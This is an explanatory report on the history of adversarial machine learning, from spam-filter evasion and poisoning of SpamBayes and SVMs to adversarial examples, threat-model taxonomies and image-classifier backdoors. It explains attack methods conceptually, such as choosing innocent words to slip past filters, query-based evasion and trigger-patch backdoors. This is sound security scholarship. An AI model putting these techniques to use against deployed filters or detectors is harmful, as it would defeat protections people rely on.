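# Adversarial machine learning: how it formed from computer security and machine learning, how it grew, and why deep networks were wrongly assumed to be robust

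## Basic terms and a spam filter example

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors and the image recognition in self-driving cars. The field formed in the 2000s from computer security and machine learning. Security researchers expect an opponent, while machine learning researchers had mostly assumed that nobody was choosing the data to cause harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defined the field as the design of learning algorithms that resist sophisticated attackers, and the study of what those attackers can and cannot do. The field grew much larger after 2013, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier mislabel a photograph.

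### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns "truck" or "frog". In symbols, the classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label f(x). The correct label for x is y.

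In supervised learning, engineers collect a training set of examples with their correct labels, and an algorithm searches a family of functions for the one that fits those examples best. Fit is measured by a loss, a number that is near zero when the output f(x) matches the label y and grows as the output gets worse. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduces the idea with a common choice, the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Training minimizes the total loss over the training set. A function can fit the training set perfectly and still be useless on new examples, as a lookup table of the training examples would be. Engineers therefore hold back a test set, labeled examples not used in training, and report how many of them the classifier gets right.

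The algorithm uses the gradient to determine how to reduce the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that number increases slightly. In training, the adjustable numbers are the model's internal parameters, or weights. In gradient descent, the algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. An attacker can use nearly the same calculation to change the input instead. She keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changes the input in the direction that raises the loss until the classifier makes a mistake.

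A deep neural network (DNN) is a model with many stacked layers, trained by gradient descent. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Because each step has a slope nearly everywhere, a computer can work backward through the layers to calculate the gradient of the final output with respect to the weights or the input pixels.

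### Two assumptions about where inputs come from

A test score is informative about future performance only if future data resemble the test data. Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution. According to Barreno and colleagues, the part of this assumption that an attacker threatens most directly is stationarity, which means that later data have the same distribution as the training set. Under that assumption, the score on a large test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. Some link between training and test data is necessary. If someone flipped every label in the test set of a two-class problem, a learner that had fitted the training data perfectly could score zero.

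The assumption does little damage in many tasks, such as sorting mail by handwritten digits, because the people who produce the inputs aren't trying to cause errors. Spammers, however, are trying to defeat the filter. Security engineers assume by default that an opponent chooses inputs to cause failure and knows the learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues compare security to chess, in which a player must anticipate the opponent's reply, and they report substantial evidence that attackers frequently try to break both independence and stationarity.

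What we should measure depends on whether messages arrive at random or a spammer chooses them. Suppose a filter classifies 99% of test messages correctly. If messages arrive at random, it will misclassify about one in a hundred. But a spammer who finds a message that the filter wrongly lets through can send it a million times, and the 99% then doesn't predict how much spam reaches the inbox.

An opponent can alter the data a model learns from, which is called a poisoning attack, or the inputs to a trained model, which is called an evasion attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers attacks that extract private information.

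### Evading a linear spam filter

The early examples of evasion came from spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a keynote lecture at a security conference, uses a message that urges the reader to start 2007 "with a bang" by buying a particular stock. The filter is linear and represents an email as a list with an entry for each word in its vocabulary, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Training gives each word a weight. The filter adds the weights of the words that occur and marks the message as spam if the total is above zero.

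| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | +2 | 0 (now "St4rt") |
| bang | +1 | +1 | 0 (now "b4ng") |
| portfolio | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| winner | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| year | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| campus | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| **Total** | | **+6, spam** | **−1, passes** |

The misspelled words are not in the filter's vocabulary, so their three points disappear and the total falls to 3, which still counts as spam. Adding the word "campus" subtracts four points, which brings the total to 3 − 4 = −1, and the message passes the filter. A human reader still gets the same sales pitch, with one extra word at the end.

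The spammer can also use the weights to choose the most effective changes. Misspelling alone would take five edits, since the total does not reach zero until all five suspicious words are gone. Adding both "university" and "campus" to the original message gives 6 − 7 = −1, so two added words would have been enough, instead of the three edits on the slide. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's history by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes early attacks on spam filters that changed the words with the largest weights first, so that few changes were needed and the message stayed readable. It also describes an early countermeasure, training filters with more even weights. If every weight in the example were +1 or −1, the original would score 5, each edit would lower the total by one, and the spammer would need five edits instead of two. However, the filter could no longer treat "campus" as stronger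 evidence than "year", which may make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

The spammer in the example can read the weights, so this is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model of her own. Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that it was unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of the classifier. They gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and tested them on real spam data. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a classifier less than one might expect.

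For a linear filter, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, which is the same for every message. A DNN's gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recompute it as she changes the input. This does not necessarily make a DNN harder to attack, though for some years a number of researchers believed that nonlinear classifiers were safer.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

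An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Take an input x that the classifier labels correctly, so that f(x) = y. A change δ turns it into an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The altered input must also be valid, so in an image no pixel may become darker than black or brighter than white. The definition does not require the smallest possible δ, and a spammer usually prefers a message that passes the filter by a wide margin to one that barely passes.

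The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A limit on the L∞ norm therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by a little. A limit on the L2 norm allows larger changes to a few pixels or very small changes across the whole image.

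The most common budget in work on images is an L∞ budget of 8/255. A digital image usually stores each color of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. With this budget, no color value changes by more than 8 of the original steps, or about 3% of the range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes this limit as ε = 8, while *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, lists it as 8/255. Both use it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

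A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. *RobustBench* also ranks models under an L2 budget of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change with L2 length 1.74, more than three times that budget. But an attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on a single number can move it by 127 steps, while the L∞ budget allows only 8. A model may therefore resist attacks well under one of these limits and badly under the other. In the spam example, the natural measure is the number of words changed, and neither norm is much use. Every entry is 0 or 1, so an L∞ budget of 1 would let the spammer rewrite the whole message.

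The formula does not check whether y is still the right label after the change, and uses the budget as a stand-in for that judgment. Mądry and colleagues chose their budget to capture images that look alike to a person, and they said that better notions of similarity remained to be found. They also pointed out that too large a budget makes the definition meaningless, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any photograph into a uniform gray rectangle, which no classifier could label correctly. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without the norm and the value of ε.

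### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change allowed. Nobody can try every possible change to 3,072 numbers, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Biggio stresses that a failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists; a better attack might have found one. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the answer would give a lower bound, but such proofs are feasible only in fairly simple cases.

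Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under an attack that takes a single gradient step, 50.0% under an attack of seven smaller steps, and 45.8% under one of twenty steps. Testing it with only the single-step attack would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, since a network of the same design reached 95.2% after ordinary training.

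Later models do better, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy is still wide. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of defended models with ordinary ones, reports clean accuracies of 82–94% and robust accuracies of 27–64% for defended models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust accuracies were measured with a standard suite of attacks, so they too are upper bounds. Even the most robust of these models misclassifies more than a third of the test images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps.

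### Three questions about the field

By 2004 researchers had shown that a few well-chosen words could defeat a linear spam filter, about ten years before the same weakness in image classifiers became widely known. This report explains how a field formed out of two disciplines that made opposite assumptions about their data, and why the people who later built deep neural networks (DNNs) missed so much of its early work.

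Many capable people believed that the larger and more complicated models would be robust, and they had reasons. What were those reasons, and at which steps does the reasoning fail?

Vassilev and colleagues found more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning since 2021 on a single preprint server, as of July 2024. But Biggio, who has worked on the subject for most of its history, told an audience in 2025 that progress was still small after more than twenty years.

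## How security and machine learning research joined, 2002 to 2013

### What each discipline brought

In the 1990s, computer security and machine learning researchers had little contact. Wenke Lee, who has worked on machine learning for security since the late 1980s, recalled at a National Academies workshop that many security researchers shied away from artificial intelligence in that decade (*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*). Attacks then became too varied for hand-written rules, so security engineers turned to classifiers that learn from examples. According to Biggio and Roli, they hoped these classifiers would catch attacks that nobody had seen before.

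Security engineers expected attackers to adapt, and spammers did. In 2005 spammers began putting their text in attached images, where text filters couldn't read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters websites use to block bots, and filter makers trained new classifiers on the images' visual features. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, because each side acts only after seeing the other's last move. They recommend that designers simulate attacks on a system and fix it before deploying it. This requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

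Machine learning researchers brought loss functions and optimization, which made it possible to calculate the most damaging change, and some theory about bad data. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, trace one line of that theory to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, in which the statistician chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Lanckriet and colleagues later applied the idea to classifiers. They assumed that the engineer knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and looked for the classifier with the lowest error under the worst distribution that fits those numbers. They considered the worst case because the engineer doesn't know the full distribution, and their work doesn't assume an attacker.

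Kearns and Li did assume an attacker, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model each training example is honest with probability 1 − β, and with probability β an adversary supplies whatever example he likes. They asked how large β can be before no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε. The limit is

β = ε / (1 + ε).

Suppose two candidate classifiers disagree about a single input, which makes up a share ε of the clean data. An adversary controls a share β of the training examples and uses all of them to present this input with the wrong label. The input then appears with the correct label at frequency (1 − β)ε and with the wrong label at frequency β. When β = (1 − β)ε, the learner cannot determine which classifier is right, however much data it has. For an error of 1%, this happens when β is just under 1%. An attacker who controls one training example in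 a hundred can therefore prevent any guarantee of 99% accuracy, though the theorem does not show how to attack a particular spam filter.

### Fake fingers and an "evil" filter

In 2002 a group around Tsutomu Matsumoto at Yokohama National University tried to fool commercial fingerprint readers with fingers cast from cheap gelatin. *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) describes how they made the molds, either by pressing live fingers into them or by processing images of prints left on glass. All 11 devices they tested accepted the gelatin fingers at "extremely high rates". Manufacturers usually didn't mention whether their products checked for a living finger. In a presentation that May, Matsumoto (2002) called the method "adversarial analysis" and argued that assessors should test biometric systems for security against fraud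 as well as accuracy.

Biggio and Roli list this study as a forerunner of the field, but it fits the definition of an adversarial example poorly. A gelatin copy has the same ridges as the enrolled person's finger, so the software correctly matches the pattern it receives. The attack exploits the sensor's inability to distinguish gelatin from skin, not anything the system has learned from data. Later researchers found the study's procedure more useful, in which outsiders attack a finished product and publish the success rate.

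Makers of spam filters were confident at the time. Most new filters were Bayesian, meaning they used word counts to estimate how much more often each word occurred in spam than in legitimate mail. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported a filtering rate of over 99.7%. He saw only two ways past such a filter, adding more innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones, and wrote that spammers were trying both without success. In *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, presented at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Yerazunis (2004) treated 99.9% as the level at which most Bayesian filters stopped improving.

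John Graham-Cumming, author of the filter POPFile, spoke at the same conference about how to beat spam filters. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC account of his method. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. When a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. Even a filter that stopped 99.9% of the copies would have let ten through, and each of those would have given him evidence about which words help.

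Other filter developers were less impressed. The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and one contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a discussion thread from February 2004, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words count as signs of legitimate mail only in a filter trained on one person's mail. The attacker also has to find out which copies reached that person's inbox. The same contributor knew of an easier trick, though he had very rarely seen it used. The spammer replies to the victim's post on a public mailing list and keeps the subject line and the full original text. This too requires a separate message for each victim, which takes far more work than sending one email to millions of addresses.

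### Classification as a game with costs

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains when a spam message passes, but every change he makes to the message reduces that gain. He therefore disguises a message only if he can get it past the classifier and still gain overall. For example, a spammer won't alter his email so much that it no longer sells the product.

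Their filter is naive Bayes, a Bayesian filter that treats the words of a message as independent. Like the filter in the stock-tip example, it is linear. The adversary wants to bring a message's total score down to the threshold with the least effort. In general, finding the best set of changes is as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. But rounding the scores to whole numbers allows an approximate solution by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller subproblems. If every added word takes the same effort, the adversary can add the most innocent words first, which for the stock tip are "university" and "campus".

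The improved filter reasons backward. Write A(x) for the message the adversary sends in place of x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that he would have turned into it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′.

If a stock tip contains "university" and "campus", the filter can infer that a spammer would have added exactly those words to a common kind of spam, so they no longer help the message get past the filter.

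Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spam messages the list had received. The adversary could make up to 20 word changes per message, adding words in one version of the attack and replacing words with synonyms in another. The table gives the results when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

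| Filter and attack | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the adversary could add words, while the adversary-aware filter did as well as if there had been no attack. This result depends on strong assumptions: each player knows the other's costs, the training data are clean, and the adversary believes he faces the ordinary filter. The figure of 93 therefore measures the defense against an attacker who doesn't know about it. This single-round test did not include what researchers now call an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

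Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over many rounds, with the adversary fitting a new naive Bayes model to the filter's decisions each time. The adversary-aware filter kept its advantage over the plain one, but when the adversary could only add words, the two sides' strategies never stabilized. The innocent words he added became common in spam, so the retrained filter scored them as suspicious. He stopped using them, the filter went back to scoring them as innocent, and he started using them again. Calculating a stable pair of strategies in advance was infeasible because n possible words give 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of labeling them, each a possible move for the classifier.

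### Finding a cheap evasion by sending test messages

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, the attacker can only send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. She starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. She needs only a passing message that differs from her ideal sales pitch in as few words as possible, so she doesn't try to reconstruct the whole filter.

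If the inputs vary continuously, an attacker can measure the weights of a linear classifier. She finds an input very close to the decision boundary and changes one feature at a time until the classification changes. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight. She then returns to her ideal input and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially, and that the attacker can get as close as she likes to the lowest possible cost.

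Words are either present or absent, so the attacker can't take small steps. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The attacker doesn't need to know which words can. She starts with the legitimate message and lists every word that differs from her sales pitch. She undoes the differences one at a time, restoring one only if the filter blocks the message without it. Then she looks for two remaining differences that she can replace with a single new one. She repeats both steps until neither shortens the list.

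The final message contains at most twice as many changes as the best one. If some passing message had fewer than half as many changes as hers, at least one of its changes would lower the score by more than two of hers combined, and she would already have replaced those two with it.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and each list of words the attacker could use.

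| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 |

The maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but is trained differently, was easier to evade because more of its weights were large. In over half the runs, the attacker changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and the excess was never more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which she never found a word that changed the filter's classification, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

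Tens of thousands of test messages are a lot, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze, and they expected an attacker with some knowledge of email to need far fewer. The filters in the experiment also stayed fixed, and Lowd and Meek did not settle whether what an attacker learned would still help after a filter was retrained. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, by Vorobeychik and Li, later extended the theory well beyond linear filters, showing that if an algorithm can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can also reverse-engineer it efficiently.

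### Poisoning the training data, 2006 to 2012

The attackers in both papers altered only the messages they sent to a trained filter. But filters retrain on new mail, and spammers write much of it. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues treated training as a second target. They sorted attacks into types, proposed defenses, and derived a lower bound, in a simplified model, on the work an attacker must do.

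Members of the same group at Berkeley then attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that scores words by their counts in spam and legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, sent it emails that contained an entire dictionary. Because these emails were correctly labeled as spam, training on them raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary, including the ordinary words in the user's legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. That is about 100 emails in the 10,000-message training set that Huang and colleagues describe.

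The attacker benefits because a user who keeps finding real mail in the spam folder will probably turn the filter off. Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which blocks one specific message, such as a customer's order to the attacker's competitor. The attacker guesses which words the message will contain and sends spam full of them. It is easiest to raise the spam scores of rare words, since few earlier messages contain them, but rare words are also less likely to appear in future mail.

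Kearns and Li had shown that an attacker who controls 1% of the training data can keep any learner from getting its error below about 1%. SpamBayes did far worse, so most of the damage probably came from how the filter learns rather than from a general limit on learning.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, objected that a 2004 technical report had described something very similar and that he hadn't seen spammers using these attacks. The second objection is relevant to how urgent the problem was in 2008, but it doesn't affect the finding about what an attacker could do.

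The Berkeley researchers also poisoned a monitor that detects attacks on a large computer network. The monitor uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker can add junk traffic along the route of a planned attack, so that the monitor learns that traffic there varies a lot and later fails to detect the real attack. In the slow version, which they call boiling frog poisoning, the attacker increases the junk by a fixed percentage each week. With weekly growth of 5% or 15%, the monitor missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to reach the same result but was harder to notice.

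People had designed the harmful data in each of these attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used an algorithm to compute it. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. The attacker adds a training point with the wrong label, computes how moving it slightly would change the error on held-out data, and moves it in the direction that increases the error. The attacker then repeats the calculation and the move. This method is gradient ascent applied to a training example. For SVMs trained on 100 images of handwritten digits, a single added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

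Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They considered knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but pointed out that an attacker could collect substitute data from the same source, and that assuming full knowledge gives a worst-case analysis. They used gradients, a machine learning researcher's method, to answer a security researcher's question about the most an informed attacker could do. In 2013 Biggio and other colleagues applied the same method to evasion.

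### Workshops, a journal issue and a name

In 2007 the main machine learning conference, then called NIPS, hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments for computer security. Pavel Laskov and Richard Lippmann edited the special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that followed. In that issue, *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) surveyed the attacks published up to then. Barreno had already written a doctoral thesis on the subject at Berkeley, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008).

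The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) takes place alongside CCS, a large security conference. If the workshop met every year, it began in 2008, since the paper by Huang and colleagues appeared at the fourth edition in October 2011 and Biggio and Roli give 2017 for the tenth. Biggio lists the first edition under 2004 to 2006, which is probably a mistake.

Biggio and Roli also list a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings. They date it to 2013, when its report came out, but it took place in September 2012.

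The subject went by several names. Dalvi and colleagues called it "adversarial classification", Lowd and Meek called it "adversarial learning", and in 2010 Barreno and colleagues preferred "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under attack. Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave a talk titled "Adversarial machine learning" at AISec in 2010, and a year later he, Huang and others developed it into a paper with the same title. Li and colleagues point out that the learner in Lowd and Meek's term is the attacker, who studies the filter, while Huang and colleagues meant learning by a defender who has an opponent.

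Machine learning conferences were late to recognize this research. In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its test-of-time award to the 2012 paper on poisoning SVMs. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) named Christian Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples for deep networks the runner-up for its test-of-time award. A conference devoted to the subject, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first met in 2023.

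### The dispute over the starting date

Biggio and Roli name a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues as the first work on adversarial machine learning. Much of the deep learning literature starts the history in 2014, when ICLR published the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field, and Biggio repeated the point in his 2025 lecture. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues also reject the 2014 date in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (2026).

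The 2026 survey adds little independent support for a starting date before 2014. Its evidence of an earlier active community is the list Biggio and Roli had already given: the NIPS workshop, the journal issue, Dagstuhl and AISec. Tekeste and colleagues even cite Biggio and Roli among the surveys that accept 2014, though Biggio and Roli rejected that date. Biggio also has an interest in an earlier date, since it gives his 2012 and 2013 papers a place in the history. But the case against 2014 doesn't depend on either survey. Dalvi and colleagues' August 2004 paper contains a formal model of the attacker, an algorithm for the attack, and a test in which a trained filter missed all 481 spam messages.

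Kearns and Li analyzed malicious training data in 1993, which could support an even earlier date. But they proved theorems about learning in general, and I know of no attack on a working system that came out of their paper at the time.

The year 2004 is the better starting date for a field that studies both attacks on trained systems and defenses against them. Li and colleagues use 2014 only for adversarial examples in deep networks, where it is a reasonable date.

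### Whether the two disciplines merged

The word "merger" suggests that the two communities came to share venues, authors and standards of evidence. The venues were mixed from the start.

| Year | Work or event | Venue | Host discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | KDD | Data mining |
| 2005 | Lowd and Meek | KDD | Data mining |
| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues | AsiaCCS | Security |
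| 2007 | Workshop on adversarial environments | NIPS | Machine learning |
| 2008 | Nelson and colleagues | USENIX workshop | Security |
| 2010 | Barreno and colleagues | *Machine Learning* | Machine learning |
| 2011 | Huang and colleagues | AISec | Security |
| 2012 | Biggio, Nelson and Laskov | ICML | Machine learning |

The list of authors is much less varied. Blaine Nelson co-wrote five of the seven papers in the table, and Tygar and Anthony Joseph of Berkeley co-wrote four. Laskov edited the journal issue and co-wrote the 2012 paper. A small group of researchers published in both disciplines, but most researchers in either discipline were not involved. Biggio and Roli's main complaint is that deep learning researchers later independently rediscovered effects this group had already studied. That could hardly have happened if the communities had merged.

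Security and machine learning researchers kept different standards of evidence for longer. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with a harmful message and has to keep it useful to her while changing it. Li and colleagues observe that deep learning researchers usually start with an ordinary image and look for a change too small for people to notice. For a security researcher, an altered list of numbers isn't an attack until somebody produces a working file or email that matches it.

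Yevgeniy Vorobeychik measured how much this difference matters for detectors of malicious PDF files, according to the National Academies workshop record. His team trained detectors against simulated attacks that could change the detector's input numbers freely, then tested them with EvadeML, a program that rewrites actual PDF files while keeping them harmful. A detector called PDFRate resisted nearly 100% of the EvadeML attacks but became somewhat less accurate on ordinary files, while another, Hidost, resisted only about 70%. The team then identified the few features a file needs to be harmful, 7 out of roughly 1,000 for Hidost, and barred the simulated attacker from changing them. After training against this more realistic attacker, Hidost resisted all of the EvadeML attacks.

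The mathematical shortcut therefore worked well enough for one detector but was misleading for the other, and researchers could tell which only by testing real files. By 2013 the two disciplines shared a subject and a small group of researchers, but they were still far from merged.

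## What the field covers: attacks sorted by threat model

In Vorobeychik's experiment, a PDF detector's resistance to attacks depended on which features his team let the simulated attacker change during training. A claim that a classifier is secure is therefore incomplete without a threat model describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Researchers also use threat models to sort attacks and to decide which problems belong to the field.

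### Goal, knowledge and capability

An attacker may want to cause errors, make a system unusable, or learn something confidential. An attacker who wants errors may need a specific one or accept any. For example, someone who alters a photograph of a cat may need the classifier to label it "dog", or may accept any label except "cat", which is easier to achieve.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete (white-box) to minimal (black-box). Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Few outsiders know everything about a deployed model, but a defense that withstands white-box attacks doesn't depend on keeping the model secret.

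Black-box attackers can still find adversarial examples. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can change one number in the input slightly and use the change in the score to estimate its slope. Doing this for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take over 3,000 queries for a single step, so methods that need fewer queries change many numbers at once. If the model returns only a label, she can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move along the decision boundary toward the image she wants misclassified, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with words. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. She may need none if she trains a substitute model and relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

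Capability means what the attacker can change. Some attackers can add training examples, some can alter only the inputs to a trained model, and some can change the model's weights or source code. An attacker who can add training examples may not control their labels. For example, a malware author can upload files to a service that supplies training data, but antivirus software labels them. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning.

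The order of moves matters too, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. If the defender moves first, the classifier has to withstand every attack someone might design after studying it.

### Three axes, applied to a spam filter

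Barreno and colleagues, whose work at Berkeley gave the field its first taxonomy, sort attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished classifier.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually by blocking legitimate inputs, that people stop using the system.
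- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack covers a broad class of them.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is causative because the attacker's emails become training data. It violates availability because the filter begins to block legitimate mail, and it is indiscriminate because it affects almost all the user's messages.

| Attack on a spam filter | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
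|---|---|---|---|
| Emails containing a whole dictionary | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Emails full of words expected in a rival's order | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Millions of emails meant to retrain Gmail's filter so that later spam passes | Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Adding "campus" to one stock tip | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |

The Gmail case is real, and Vassilev and colleagues date several large campaigns of this kind to about 2016. The last row would change if the spammer didn't care which of his messages arrived, since he could then send whichever advertisement passed most easily.

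These distinctions affect what a defender should monitor. Indiscriminate poisoning usually lowers a model's accuracy enough for ordinary performance checks to reveal it. Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which the defender trains the filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it lowers accuracy. A dictionary email should fail this test, but an email aimed at a single future message is more likely to pass because it would barely change accuracy on other mail.

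Vassilev and colleagues' history of the subject misclassifies Kearns and Li's work on the influence axis. It lists the work among the early evasion attacks, but the adversary in Kearns and Li's model corrupts training examples, which Vassilev and colleagues themselves define as poisoning.

### Attacks at training time and test time

Biggio arranges attacks in a grid by influence (rows) and violation (columns), and adds privacy as a violation for attacks that reveal confidential information about a model or its users.

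| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training time** | Targeted poisoning, backdoors | Indiscriminate poisoning, sponge poisoning | Poisoning that makes later leaks easier |
| **Test time** | Evasion | Sponge attacks | Model extraction, model inversion, membership inference |

An attacker who can't edit an image's pixels directly can still try to evade an image classifier by altering the physical scene. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems and black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. Such objects are harder to design than changes to an image file because they have to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

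Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. A backdoor makes the error depend on a trigger that the attacker can add to any input later. In 2017 Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and gave those images a label of their choice. The trained network worked normally on clean images but gave the chosen label to any image with the patch. A backdoor attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the later input.

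Backdoors are difficult to define from the data alone. A network that learns to label images containing a certain patch as trucks has learned a real regularity in its training set, just as it does when it learns that wheels suggest a truck. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature. A defender therefore has to make an assumption, such as that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

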